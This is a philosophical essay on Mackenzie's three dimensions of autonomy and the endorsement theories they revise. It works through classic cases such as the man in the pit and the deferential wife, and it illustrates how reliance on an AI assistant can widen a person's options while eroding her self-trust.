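# Self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization: three dimensions of autonomy and how AI assistants affect them

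## Mackenzie's three dimensions and the endorsement theories they revise

Personal autonomy is the capacity to decide for oneself how to live and to act on that decision. The word comes from Greek politics, where an autonomous city made its own laws. Immanuel Kant applied it to individuals and held that an autonomous will gives itself the moral law. Later writers distinguish Kant's moral autonomy from personal autonomy, which someone can have while living badly. Personal autonomy is a reason for doctors to ask for consent and for liberal states to let adults make their own mistakes.

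Philosophers have never agreed on what autonomy is. Catriona Mackenzie thinks this is partly because they have been looking for one thing. In "Three Dimensions of Autonomy", a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she proposed three dimensions. Self-determination concerns the freedom and opportunities a person has. Self-governance concerns their capacity to act on values that are their own, and self-authorization concerns whether they and others regard them as entitled to run their life.

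An invented case shows how a person might gain autonomy in one dimension while losing it in another. A fifty-year-old bookkeeper loses her job and uses an AI assistant to look for another. With its help she finds openings in trades she had never considered, learns which of her qualifications carry over, and writes her applications. After six months she has more real choices than at any time in the past two decades, but she no longer trusts herself to make them. She asks the assistant whether an interview went well, whether a salary is fair, and whether she is right to dislike a manager she has just met. When its answer differs from her own impression, she drops the impression. If a friend asked whether she was glad to have the assistant, she would sincerely say yes. On the theories of autonomy that have dominated the field since the 1970s, that answer would count strongly in favour of considering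 her autonomous.

### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt built the basic model in a 1971 paper. People have first-order desires to do things, such as smoke or finish a letter, and second-order desires about their desires. One kind of second-order desire is the second-order volition, the wish for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving for a drug in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. That doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favour of the drug. The unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that a different desire would move him to act. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt holds that the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have.

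Even Frankfurt's original model distinguished approval from control, as the case of the willing addict shows. He takes the drug and is content to be someone who takes it, but he would take it even if he weren't content. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's reading of Frankfurt, this man acts freely and is responsible for what he does, yet lacks free will, because his desire matches his wishes about it only by coincidence.

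Frankfurt was writing about free will, as John Christman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, and other writers absorbed his two-level model into the theory of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin applied it to autonomy directly. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he says a person is autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them and assimilate those influences to themselves, provided the identification meets certain procedural constraints (roughly, that nobody brought it about by manipulation or deceit). He later dropped the explicit demand for identification and instead required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires.

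These are endorsement theories, which make a person's autonomy depend on whether they approve of their own motives. They are appealing because they identify which decisions deserve protection from well-meaning interference, namely those rooted in what the person values, without ranking ways to live, so a nun and a gambler can both count as autonomous. Later sections use a closely related idea, the endorsement test, which is any rule that judges an influence on a person by whether that person approves of it, now, later or on reflection. The test applies to influences the same idea that the theories apply to motives.

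The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes two long-standing objections to endorsement theories. The first is that a hypnotist might implant both a desire and the second-order desire that approves it. Frankfurt's theory would still count the first desire as the person's own, because it does not consider how desires were formed. The second objection is a regress. If a first-order desire is mine because a second-order desire endorses it, something must make the second-order desire mine, and appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question again. Frankfurt answered that the series can end when a person makes a "decisive commitment", without reservation, and sees no reason to go on deliberating. His later papers accordingly speak of identifying wholeheartedly with a desire. But it is strange to require wholeheartedness of everybody, since people who inherit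 conflicting traditions, or who live in a racist society, may be ambivalent for good reason, as Edwina Barvosa-Carter and Marina Oshana have both argued.

Endorsement theorists disagree about how to stop the regress. Joel Anderson, in *Disputing Autonomy*, distinguishes structural theories such as Frankfurt's, which focus on how a person's desires are arranged, from procedural theories such as Dworkin's and Christman's, which focus on how the person came to have them. Christman gave this history the largest role. His 1991 test for autonomy includes the process that produced a desire, so someone brainwashed into a desire is not autonomous with respect to it. His mature account, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), no longer requires approval. A motive is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after adequate reflection that includes how they came to have it, given their identity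 over time and their position in the world.

Under that formula, a person need not embrace a motive, as Frankfurt requires, or even have thought about it; what matters is how they would feel if they reflected on it. But the formula is stricter than Frankfurt's in one respect, because the reflection must cover the motive's origins. A person may be happy with an ambition until they learn that a parent instilled it by lying to them. Christman adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that theories of his kind set rather stringent conditions on the circumstances in which the reflection takes place. The bookkeeper may well still meet Christman's conditions, because she knows how her reliance on the assistant grew, nobody deceived her, and she feels no estrangement from it when she looks back over the half year.

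### Why Mackenzie gave up the single idea

Mackenzie comes to these theories from the feminist literature on relational autonomy. Natalie Stoljar writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* that feminists at first distrusted the notion of autonomy because it seemed to glorify the self-sufficient man. Relational theorists kept the notion but rejected the ideal of self-sufficiency, holding that social relations help cause autonomy or are part of what it is.

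Relational theories differ over whether social conditions only affect autonomy or are part of its definition. On a causal view, relationships and social conditions strengthen or impair a person's autonomy much as diet affects health, but autonomy remains a feature of the person. Parents and teachers matter because the capacity would never develop without them. On a constitutive view, some social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Oshana holds that autonomy is actual power and authority over the choices that direct one's life, so a slave lacks autonomy regardless of how the slave reflects.

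The two sides conflict because each treats its condition as the whole of autonomy. Oshana argues that a person whom others effectively control does not run their own life, whatever that person thinks about it, and endorsement theories miss this. Christman replied that her view also denies autonomy to people who, under crushing oppression, still make plans and hold commitments that are recognizably theirs. Mackenzie grants both points. She thinks they look incompatible only because both sides are trying to define one word, self-governance, by a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. If control over one's circumstances is one dimension and governing oneself by one's own values is another, the oppressed person with firm commitments can be low on the first and high on the second.

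Mackenzie argues that endorsement theories based on identification or coherence among a person's desires at the moment of choice leave out how the person came to be as they are. Oppression can shape the preferences and values a person relies on when endorsing a desire. The stock example is the deferential wife, who counts her own interests as less important than her husband's. Mackenzie also objects that these theories treat inner conflict as a failure of self-government, although some conflict is a normal part of having an identity. Other relational theorists concluded that theories of autonomy should drop authenticity. Mackenzie kept it because she thinks self-governance needs some account of the self that governs, and she adopted Christman's version of authenticity.

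### The seven conditions

Each dimension contains two or three conditions, for a total of seven. Mateusz Penczek (2024) sorts them by whether they concern the person or the person's surroundings. His *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* is a Polish study of Mackenzie's theory as she developed it from 2014 to 2021.

| Dimension | Condition | What it requires | Where it lies |
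|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom | Political and personal liberties | Surroundings |
| Self-determination | Opportunity | Real access to worthwhile options | Surroundings |
| Self-governance | Authenticity | Values and commitments the person accepts as their own | Person |
| Self-governance | Competence | The skills to choose and act in line with them | Person |
| Self-authorization | Answerability | Readiness to give, defend and revise one's reasons | Person |
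| Self-authorization | Self-evaluative attitudes | Self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem | Person |
| Self-authorization | Social recognition | Treatment by others as someone whose decisions count | Surroundings |

Mackenzie defines self-determination as having "the freedom and opportunities to make and enact choices of practical import" to one's life, meaning choices about what to value, who to be and what to do. (This is unrelated to self-determination theory, a theory of motivation in psychology.) The freedom condition covers freedom of speech, conscience, association and movement, as well as freedom from coercion, exploitation and manipulation. A technology that gives advice can therefore reduce people's freedom by manipulating them, whether or not they mind.

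For the opportunity condition, Mackenzie draws on Joseph Raz and on Oshana. Raz's options are ways of life, such as a profession, parenthood or membership of a church. They rest on social practices with rules and shared meanings, and are open only to people who have learned the relevant skills. Of forty advertised vacancies, therefore, only those in occupations the bookkeeper could actually enter and live count as options. To specify which opportunities matter, Mackenzie borrows from the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be with their resources. She has no fixed list of capabilities and prefers one that suits the context and that people agree on through democratic deliberation. Where freedom and opportunity conflict, she gives opportunity priority, so the most important liberties are those that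 give people substantial options. Libertarians, who read the freedom condition expansively, would resist this priority, which she does not defend at length.

Self-governance is having the skills and capacities to make choices that express, or cohere with, one's "reflectively constituted diachronic practical identity". A practical identity, a notion Mackenzie takes from Christine Korsgaard, is a person's working idea of who they are, including the commitments and values that make some actions worth doing and others unthinkable. It is diachronic because it lasts and changes over time, and reflectively constituted because the person has partly shaped it through reflection. The authenticity condition applies Christman's test to this identity.

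Mackenzie's competence condition requires more than the ability to understand and weigh information, which is most of what medical ethicists usually require. She adds self-control and decisiveness, along with skills she thinks philosophers have neglected because they favor rational reflection: reading one's own and other people's emotions, imagining living differently, and talking things through. The idea of autonomy as a set of skills comes mainly from Diana Meyers. Penczek also counts Marilyn Friedman's account among the models for this dimension; on Friedman's view, people are autonomous when they act on wants they have reflected on and reaffirmed. Talking things through is particularly important to Mackenzie because she doubts that people know themselves mainly by looking inward, and holds that they find out what they think in conversation. Any conversational partner can therefore help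 shape the self that governs, for better or worse.

Self-authorization means seeing oneself as entitled, or in Mackenzie's terms as having the "normative authority", to make one's own choices and live by one's own values. Mackenzie had earlier treated something like it as a requirement of self-governance. She came to regard this as a mistake, and cites her own *Relational Autonomy, Normative Authority and Perfectionism* (2008) among the works that made it. Treating self-authorization as a separate dimension lets her describe a person who has good skills, settled values and plenty of options but does not feel entitled to decide.

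Its first condition, which Mackenzie calls accountability and this report calls answerability, comes from Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund. An answerable person is prepared to give reasons when others ask, to defend them, and to revise them under criticism, and considers themselves entitled to ask the same of others. They don't have to persuade anyone, and no particular person has a right to their explanation. The condition also doesn't require independence from all authority. Nussbaum had assumed that autonomy in this sense excludes religious faith, but Mackenzie replies that it excludes only dogmatism, religious or other, in which the appeal to authority bypasses the person's own reflection. Suppose the bookkeeper's daughter asks her why she turned down a job. She could begin her answer with "The assistant thought it was a poor fit", but if she has nothing to add, she is only slightly answerable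 for that decision.

Mackenzie uses Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth's account of the self-evaluative attitudes. Self-respect is seeing oneself as the moral equal of others and as a legitimate source of reasons. Self-trust is the ability to rely on one's own convictions, feelings and judgments, and self-esteem is the sense that one's life and commitments are worthwhile. Carolyn McLeod had already shown that self-trust is important for decisions in health care. The last condition, social recognition, requires others to regard the person as having the standing of an autonomous agent. Mackenzie looks for it in close relationships, workplaces, clinics and state institutions.

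Mackenzie requires only that these attitudes be "appropriate", and she holds that people meet the condition to different degrees, which leaves room for the many sensible people who doubt the worth of what they do. She admits that it is difficult to tell appropriate self-trust from misplaced self-trust, and she leaves that question to others. This is a serious omission when the theory is applied to AI advice. If the assistant judges salaries better than the bookkeeper does, some loss of confidence in her own judgment of salaries is a correction rather than an injury, but the theory alone gives no way to determine how much.

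### Degrees, thresholds and scope

Mackenzie answers two objections to treating autonomy as one concept with three dimensions. The first is that a single idea may underlie all three. She replies that many social concepts, unlike gold or water, resist definition by necessary and sufficient conditions, and that philosophers keep looking for such definitions because they like tidy boundaries. The second is that three separate terms should replace "autonomy". She replies that the word is useful in law, medicine and politics, and that people can keep using it while distinguishing what it covers. The second reply is more convincing, because a concept's resistance to neat definition does not show that its parts belong together. The better evidence that they do is causal, since the three dimensions support and damage one another so regularly that anyone who cares about one has reason to attend to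 the others.

Each of the seven conditions is a matter of degree, and they are not jointly necessary and sufficient, so a person can fall short on one and still count as autonomous. How far short they can fall depends on the purpose. For democratic citizenship, Mackenzie suggests, a society might set a high threshold for self-determination, with extensive liberties and opportunities, and quite a low one for self-governance, since few people would want the right to vote to depend on a test of reflective skill. For a medical decision, the emphasis shifts to whether the patient has the relevant competence, decides from their own values and seems able to answer for the choice. If the patient falls below the threshold, the usual remedy is to help them decide, and a guardian or relative decides for them only where that is more appropriate.

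Mackenzie treats people's standing as moral equals as not a matter of degree, so someone who meets a condition of autonomy only to a low degree is owed the same respect as anyone else. Nor does falling short on a condition entitle others to take over that person's decisions. Where poor treatment has damaged someone's capacities, she argues, this is a reason to support them and to reform the institutions responsible.

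Assessments of autonomy vary in scope as well as purpose. They can be local, about one decision; programmatic, about one area of life such as work or money; or global, about a life as a whole. Someone may have a great deal of autonomy at work but live under a partner's domination at home, and an addict whose global autonomy is badly impaired may still be able to refuse a particular medical treatment autonomously. The assessment of the bookkeeper's autonomy depends on whether it covers the salary she accepted last Tuesday or her working life since she was dismissed.

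Penczek regards this flexibility as one of the theory's main strengths, and it answers a familiar objection. Critics of externalist theories, which include social circumstances among the conditions of autonomy, object that these theories disqualify capable people who live, perhaps by choice, in illiberal communities. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Serene Khader argues on feminist grounds against socially constitutive accounts, most of which she describes as requiring social conditions that meet a moral standard oppressive conditions fail. Mackenzie's account is constitutive, since freedom, opportunity and recognition are among its conditions, and also causal, since upbringing and company shape skills and self-trust. But because no external condition is strictly necessary, a lack of liberty or recognition does not on its own show that a person lacks autonomy.

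One drawback of letting the assessor decide which conditions count, and how much, is that the theory commits to less, which is partly why it is hard to refute by counterexample. On Penczek's reading, a higher level of one condition can, up to a point, offset a shortfall in another, though deficits in self-governance are the hardest to make up. Mackenzie does not specify how much additional opportunity makes up for a given loss of self-trust, and it is doubtful that anyone could. It is therefore safer to use her account to report a person's standing on each dimension separately, as an autonomy profile, and to argue openly about trade-offs. The bookkeeper's profile would show a clear gain in opportunity and a clear loss of self-trust, with her authenticity apparently intact.

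### How the dimensions affect one another

Mackenzie describes the three dimensions as distinct but causally interdependent. *Relational autonomy*, her later handbook chapter, repeats this description and offers the distinction as a way to settle the dispute between theorists who locate autonomy within the person and those who also include the person's surroundings.

The best-described chain of effects starts from social recognition. Mackenzie's example is an employee whose boss and colleagues subject her to constant sexist and racist abuse. They treat her as someone whose views do not count, and unless she is unusually resilient, she begins to see herself the same way, and her self-respect and self-trust weaken. Self-governance requires her to decide which of her desires amount to reasons, which feelings deserve attention, and what to do when her roles conflict. This interpretive work is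 harder when she does not trust her own reactions. She will also be slower to defend her decisions to others, since that takes some confidence that they are hers to defend. Penczek adds that if someone is refused the status of an autonomous person for long enough, the skills that make up the capacity for autonomy may deteriorate too.

Another chain begins with limited opportunity. People with few options often adjust their preferences to match. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fox who decides he never wanted the grapes he cannot reach. Mackenzie points out that the lack of options then harms people's sense of who they are and what they might be, as well as limiting what they can do. Someone who has never pictured another kind of life gets little practice at imagining one, so competence suffers along with authenticity.

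Mackenzie supports these psychological claims with philosophical literature and cites no measurements of how often or how strongly the effects occur. She says that the self-evaluative attitudes "typically" depend on how others regard a person, and allows for heroic exceptions. The claims are plausible as tendencies. They also suggest that a gain in one dimension can repair a loss in another, or that the loss can undermine the gain. Her examples of oppression don't show this because all the dimensions get worse together. The bookkeeper's new options could restore her confidence, as a first good interview often does, or her shaken confidence could keep her from using them, which would make the gain in opportunity smaller than it looked.

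### Where endorsement enters, and what Penczek would add

The endorsement theories address only one of the seven conditions, authenticity, which requires that people accept their own motives in Christman's sense of not being alienated from them. This acceptance does not decide whether the other conditions are met. Someone can accept their motives and still be manipulated, lack worthwhile opportunities, be unable to imagine alternatives, or go unrecognized by colleagues. Approval does have some bearing on the other conditions, because what people value helps determine which opportunities are important to them, and self-esteem is itself a kind of approval. Even so, approving of one's life is different from approving of whatever influenced it. The bookkeeper's gladness about her assistant is evidence that her reliance on it does not offend her values, but it is little evidence of whether she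 trusts herself. Whether a better endorsement test could cover the other conditions is a separate question.

Penczek argues that the authenticity condition cannot really be met. When people reflect critically on a part of their identity, they judge it by standards that come from other parts they are not questioning at the time. For the verdict to confer authenticity, he argues, those standards would have to be authentic too, which requires further reflection with further standards. This either never ends or ends in something inborn or absorbed from the surroundings without reflection, which is then neither authentic nor inauthentic. He also rejects a more modest defence, on which reflection merely keeps a person's identity reasonably integrated, because unconscious motives, whose existence Mackenzie accepts, can distort the reflection unnoticed.

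This objection is a version of the old regress, and it is strongest against the view that a motive is either authentic or not, and that its authenticity must come from a pure source. Mackenzie does not need that view. If authenticity comes in degrees, a value that has survived honest reflection on its history has a better claim to be the person's own than an unexamined one, even though the reflection started from standards the person did not choose. The point about unconscious motives shows that such reflection is fallible, but not that it is useless. Still, the objection should lower one's confidence in any verdict of authenticity, especially where the same influence has shaped both the motive and the standards by which the person judges it.

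Penczek's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Mackenzie's conditions describe what a person has (liberties, skills, an identity, attitudes, a standing), while an autonomous decision requires the person to use them. Someone able to decide in line with their identity can still fail to do so on a particular occasion. For judging single decisions, Penczek would therefore add a condition to self-governance, that the decision cohere with the person's practical identity or at least not contradict it. He finds it odd that Mackenzie omits this condition, since her own definition mentions choices that express or cohere with that identity. But the definition requires only that a person have the skills to make such choices, not that they use them. He adds that an assessment of a single decision should always give great weight to the circumstances at the time, because coercion, deception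 or manipulation may have affected that decision alone.

Penczek's added condition matters for people who take advice from machines. Suppose the bookkeeper has always put living near her elderly father ahead of pay, and neither her values nor her skills have changed. One evening, tired, she accepts a post four hours away by train because the assistant ranked it first. She could meet Mackenzie's seven conditions about as well as she did the day before. Penczek's condition is needed to explain why this decision was not an exercise of self-governance.

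## Philosophical examples that separate the three dimensions

The bookkeeper gains on one dimension and loses on another, so her case alone does not show what each dimension contributes to autonomy. Philosophers have invented simpler cases, each about a person with one obvious deficit, and have argued over whether that deficit makes the person less autonomous.

### The man in the pit

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there, unable to climb out or call for help. He has enough food, and once he gets used to the place he does not suffer. But he can hardly move, and his only choices are whether to eat now or a little later, sleep now or a little later, and scratch his left ear or not. Raz says this man does not lead an autonomous life, although he makes choices all day.

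The man may still have settled values, good judgment and confidence in that judgment. Mackenzie sets two conditions for self-determination, freedom and opportunity. Nobody coerces or deceives the man, so he arguably meets the freedom condition and fails only the opportunity condition.

Raz pairs him with a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal constantly hunts. She makes momentous decisions every hour, all about staying alive. Raz takes the two cases to show that the number of options is a poor measure. People need a variety of options, including some that shape a life and some that hardly matter. Raz requires an adequate range, whereas Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues for the range that is best for the person, and thinks that even adequacy demands more than people usually suppose. The options of the man in the pit fall short on either standard, but less extreme cases will be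 harder to judge.

On Frankfurt's theory, little is wrong with the man's desires, since he is presumably content to be moved by hunger and sleepiness. If asked whether he approved of being in the pit, he would probably say no, so an endorsement test would give the right answer, but only while he minded being there. After ten years he might decide, like Elster's fox, that he had never much cared for walking, and he would still have just as few options. Even a hermit who had always wanted to sit still and pray would lack something in the pit, because he could not leave if he changed his mind.

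### The woman who accepts the regime

Marina Oshana describes a woman, whom she calls Taliban Woman, living in Afghanistan under the Taliban before 2001. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* quotes the case: she has "embraced the role of subservience and the abdication of independence", believing that the Quran requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces Oshana's list of the restrictions the regime places on her. She may not earn her own living. Her children belong legally to their father and, if he dies, to his male relatives, and she has no say in their schooling. She must wear a burqa in public, and she can travel only with permission and a male relative. Any show of independence would bring harsh punishment.

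Oshana holds that this woman is not autonomous, however sincerely she accepts her situation, because her way of life continues only as long as others allow it. Under an endorsement test, the woman would count as autonomous. Oshana also describes the reverse case, a newly released prisoner of sound mind who would rather go back to prison. She counts him as autonomous despite this preference, because he now has the power to run his own affairs.

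On Mackenzie's account, the woman severely lacks freedom and opportunity, but her self-governance may be high if she came to her faith by reflection and understands what she gives up for it. The case isolates self-determination less neatly than the pit does, because the regime also refuses to treat her decisions as ones that count. She therefore lacks social recognition, which is part of self-authorization. She may or may not have self-respect, since a woman in her legal position could think herself the moral equal of every man in the country or worth less than her brothers.

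The woman's situation also differs from that of the man in the pit because nobody is in charge of him. If she had a guardian who agreed to whatever she asked, she would have many more opportunities but would still need permission for each of them.

### The deferential wife

The deferential wife in Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (2012 online edition, first published in 1973) lives under no such regime. She buys the clothes her husband likes, entertains the guests he wants to see, and moves to another city for his career without giving her own friendships any weight. He does not defer to her in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, agrees that women are the equals of men, denies that anyone is violating her rights, and is proud of how well she serves her family.

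Hill wanted to know how servility could be a moral fault when the servile person sacrifices only her own interests. He answered, and restates in *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), that such a person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights, because she either is unaware of them or values them too little. Theorists of autonomy later took up the example because, as Andrea Westlund points out, the wife seems entirely unambivalent and so passes Frankfurt's test of wholeheartedness.

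They disagree about what is wrong. Oshana says the wife lacks autonomy because she *is* subservient, whether or not she wants to be, which makes the problem one of self-determination. Susan Babbitt places the problem in the wife's identity. She argues that the wife would choose deference even with full information and a vivid grasp of the alternatives, because her sense of self consists of habitual servility.

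Suppose the wife has her own money, loyal friends and a right to divorce. Her options are then as good as her neighbor's, and in Mackenzie's terms her clearest failure is in self-authorization, since she does not treat her own wishes as a source of reasons. Her self-governance is harder to assess. She is not alienated from her values, but she has formed so few that this is an easy test to pass. Wieland argues in *The Abnegated Self* that people who abnegate themselves can explain what they do, but the reasons they give are someone else's. The wife could explain at length why the move was a good idea, but only in terms of her husband's prospects.

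### The gaslighted woman

Paul Benson's 1994 example is meant to show that a person can lack free agency even when nothing is wrong with her desires or reasoning. In the example, a Victorian woman is imaginative, excitable and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician she trusts, mistakes this for mental instability, as other doctors did at the time. She comes to believe him, loses confidence in her ability to deal with other people, and avoids company.

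The term "gaslighting" comes from the story filmed in 1944 as *Gaslight*, in which a husband deliberately makes his wife think she is losing her mind. *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* (Allen 2008) explains why Benson changed the plot. The wife in the film would reject her loss of confidence if she learned of her husband's scheme. In Benson's version, the wife forms her low opinion of herself on the best scientific authority available to her, with no scheme involved, so she would apparently accept how she came to hold it. Benson concludes that free agency also requires a sense of one's own worthiness to act, which means regarding oneself as competent to answer for one's conduct.

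In Mackenzie's terms, the woman lacks self-trust, and her husband and the medical profession deny her recognition. Her values remain her own. The argument does not depend on Victorian wives having few legal rights. A woman today with a career, a bank account and a husband who is a respected psychiatrist could lose her self-trust in the same way.

Some philosophers would not call this gaslighting. In *Normative Isolation*, Bagnoli (2023) holds that gaslighting aims at domination and succeeds when the victim acquiesces through loss of self-respect, whereas the husband in Benson's example wants his wife to get well. His good intentions affect how much he is to blame, but they do not restore her confidence.

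Allen tries to defend the endorsement test by arguing that the wife would reject the process that led her to withdraw if she learned that her husband had misdiagnosed her. He recognizes that this isn't enough, because people often act on false information without becoming unfree, as when they take an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast. He argues that the wife's case is different because her "primary self-esteem", the ability to evaluate her own abilities, character and conduct, is damaged. Without it she cannot properly use her skills in deliberation, so her approval counts only once she knows whether those skills were working.

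This repair gets the case right, but the verdict now depends little on the endorsement. An assessor must already know that the wife has lost her self-trust, and that the loss is unwarranted, to know what she must be told before her answer counts. Allen's variations support this reading. He describes a tormentor who does the same damage as a liar by dwelling on his victim's real faults as if they could not be fixed.

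Mackenzie left open how much self-trust is warranted, and Carolyn McLeod gives part of an answer. McLeod holds that self-distrust is unjustified when people underestimate their own competence in the matter at hand. Benson's woman does this, and the bookkeeper probably does too when she drops her dislike of a manager, since she has met the manager and the assistant has not.

| Example | Self-determination | Self-governance | Self-authorization | Does the person approve? |
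|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the pit | Almost no opportunity | Can be intact | Can be intact | Of his desires, yes; of the pit, only if he has adapted to it |
| Taliban Woman | Little freedom or opportunity | Can be high | No recognition; self-respect could go either way | Yes |
| Deferential wife | Can be intact | Doubtful, because she has few values of her own | Little self-respect or answerability | Yes |
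| Gaslighted woman | Can be intact | Values and reasoning intact, at least at first | Little self-trust or recognition | Yes, unless she learns of the misdiagnosis |

### Whether a lack of options is a lack of autonomy

John Christman and other internalists, who think autonomy depends on a person's psychology, object to the first column of this table. They agree that the man in the pit and Taliban Woman lack something important, but they say it is freedom, and that calling it autonomy confuses two different goods.

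In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Mackenzie reports that Christman deals with people's circumstances in his theory of justice, which would guarantee everyone basic capabilities, rights and liberties because these enable autonomy. He can therefore condemn the regime without denying that the woman governs herself. Mackenzie agrees that claims of justice are distinct from the conditions of self-governance, but she replies that self-determination is typically a practical precondition of self-governance, and that securing it is a matter of basic justice.

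That reply does not show that self-determination is part of autonomy, because a precondition of autonomy need not be part of it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, point out that people need oxygen to be autonomous, but access to oxygen is not an aspect of autonomy. They classify material, economic, legal, cultural and informational resources in the same way.

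A better argument for Mackenzie's view starts from Raz's interest in the autonomous *life*, in which people are part authors of their own story. People who can choose but never have a choice worth making do not lead such a life, just as someone with musical talent but no instrument does not have a career in music. This idea is less useful for judging whether a patient's refusal of surgery is valid. The disagreement is thus partly about whether to use the word "autonomy" to assess a whole life or a single decision, and Mackenzie's varying thresholds leave room for both.

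The classification still matters in practice. Christman can leave options out of his account of autonomy because his theory of justice protects them. A company that adopted his account of autonomy without his theory of justice could narrow people's options and truthfully report that it had respected their autonomy, as long as they did not feel alienated from what they wanted.

### Disrespect and ideals of life

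Internalists also object on moral grounds. Christman argues that on Oshana's account people count as autonomous only if they hold certain values or receive certain kinds of treatment, even if they do not want it. He calls this perfectionism, meaning that it builds an ideal of how to live into a theory meant for people with different ideals. Other critics add that telling a competent, devout woman she is not autonomous is disrespectful, because it overrules her own judgment about what matters in her life.

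Uma Narayan describes a real case, the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know this restricts their education and movement and makes them dependent on male relatives, but they also value the propriety and social standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. She considers a normal adult autonomous if they have no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and are not under outright coercion.

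According to an essay in *The Philosopher*, development programs that ignored women's wishes have increased the women's workload and exposure to violence. Some programs concerned with girls who leave school early overlooked their reasons for leaving, such as violence at school or the greater economic security of marriage. Denying these girls small loans because they had left school made their situation worse.

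Mackenzie's reply depends on her view that an external deficit alone does not settle whether someone is autonomous. She can say that the regime has taken away Taliban Woman's self-determination without suggesting that the woman's faith is not her own. Daventry and Stoljar, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have argued more generally that describing someone as lacking autonomy does not in itself disrespect them. That seems right when the deficit is external, since someone who reports that the state forbids a woman to travel is criticizing the state.

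Mackenzie's approach also helps explain why the examples have never settled the argument. Khader (2020) observes that feminist theorists have different intuitions about autonomy under oppression. Some see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana treats the same person as a central example of diminished autonomy. If autonomy has several dimensions, both reactions may be sound, because the activist can be very confident in their own authority but have few opportunities.

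The charge of perfectionism is harder to answer. Mackenzie judges opportunities by a list of capabilities and regards restrictions on self-determination as unjust, and Taliban Woman might well reject both the list and the judgment. One reply is that such evaluations are unavoidable. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from Charles Taylor, in which a ban on someone's religion violates their autonomy but a red traffic light does not, although both stop people from doing what they want. Explaining the difference requires a view of what is important in human life. The example shows that every usable account of autonomy contains some evaluation, but not how much is acceptable. Christman's account contains less than Oshana's or Mackenzie's.

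Westlund tries to avoid ranking values by making answerability the test of autonomy. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to take up other people's criticisms and respond to them, though they do not convince her, and Westlund counts only her as autonomous. On this view, the deferential wife lacks autonomy because she is not prepared to answer for her life with reasons of her own. A wife who had thought hard about marriage and could defend a life of service might behave much the same from day to day and still be autonomous.

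This reply answers the charge of disrespect well, because it invites the woman to speak for herself. Critics think it counts too many people as autonomous. Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well academically and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She might defend the fashion industry's standards fluently because she has absorbed them so completely.

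Allen gives a contrasting example, Friedrich, who believes he is a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich can measure his conduct against his own ideals but could never make anyone else understand it. Allen thinks that free people need to answer only to themselves. Friedrich's case and the student's both count against the view that autonomy is only answerability. They are weaker objections to Mackenzie, who treats answerability as one condition among several. She can say that the student is answerable but has too little self-esteem, and that Friedrich governs himself but is less able to answer to others.

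### Four dimensions, two or six

Suzy Killmister divides autonomy differently in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* (2017), finding four dimensions within self-governance. These are, roughly, the commitments that make people who they are (self-definition), how well their conduct fits those commitments (self-unification), how far they carry out what they decide (self-realization), and their capacity to take on commitments (self-constitution). Her scheme can distinguish a man who abandons every resolution from one who keeps resolutions he does not believe in, whereas Mackenzie would place both under self-governance. It also covers what people do with their capacities, which Penczek found missing from Mackenzie's conditions. But it has no separate dimensions for opportunity and social recognition, so it is less suited to showing what is wrong in the pit.

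Carina Prunkl, who works on the ethics of AI, uses two dimensions of autonomy to explain why policy documents that all promise to protect it recommend different things. Some warn against manipulation by AI systems, while others want people to keep control over which decisions they delegate. Prunkl calls the first concern authenticity, which is whether people's beliefs, values and motives are their own. She calls the second agency, which is whether people can carry out their choices and have meaningful options. Authenticity corresponds closely to Mackenzie's self-governance, and agency to her self-determination.

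The division is useful to regulators because the remedies differ. A rule against manipulative design does not help someone who has no alternative to an automated decision. Prunkl mentions self-authorization as a further dimension but does not develop it. Without it, the gaslighted woman's case is hard to classify. She could have many options, and her values are her own. Her husband did not manipulate her, and she would have accepted his reasons on reflection, which weakens the case for calling her belief in her incompetence inauthentic because of its origin.

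Laitinen and Sahlgren's model for AI systems has six parts: a person's capacities for self-determination, the duties these create for others, respect from others, self-respect, the actual exercise of autonomy, and external resources. Like Killmister, they make exercise part of autonomy, so a person who has every capacity and opportunity but lives by blind deference is not fully autonomous. In their account of duties, they base the right to respect for one's autonomy on people's potential as well as their developed capacities. If only people who were already autonomous had this right, an upbringing that kept girls from ever developing autonomy would not violate it.

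Their model also separates two things that Mackenzie groups under self-determination. Coercion and manipulation are forms of disrespect, while a lack of options can be a lack of resources. This distinguishes Taliban Woman, whom other people control, from the man in the pit, whom nobody has wronged. But the model has no separate category for answerability, so the deferential wife would count as lacking self-respect or as failing to exercise her autonomy, and Westlund's more specific diagnosis would be lost.

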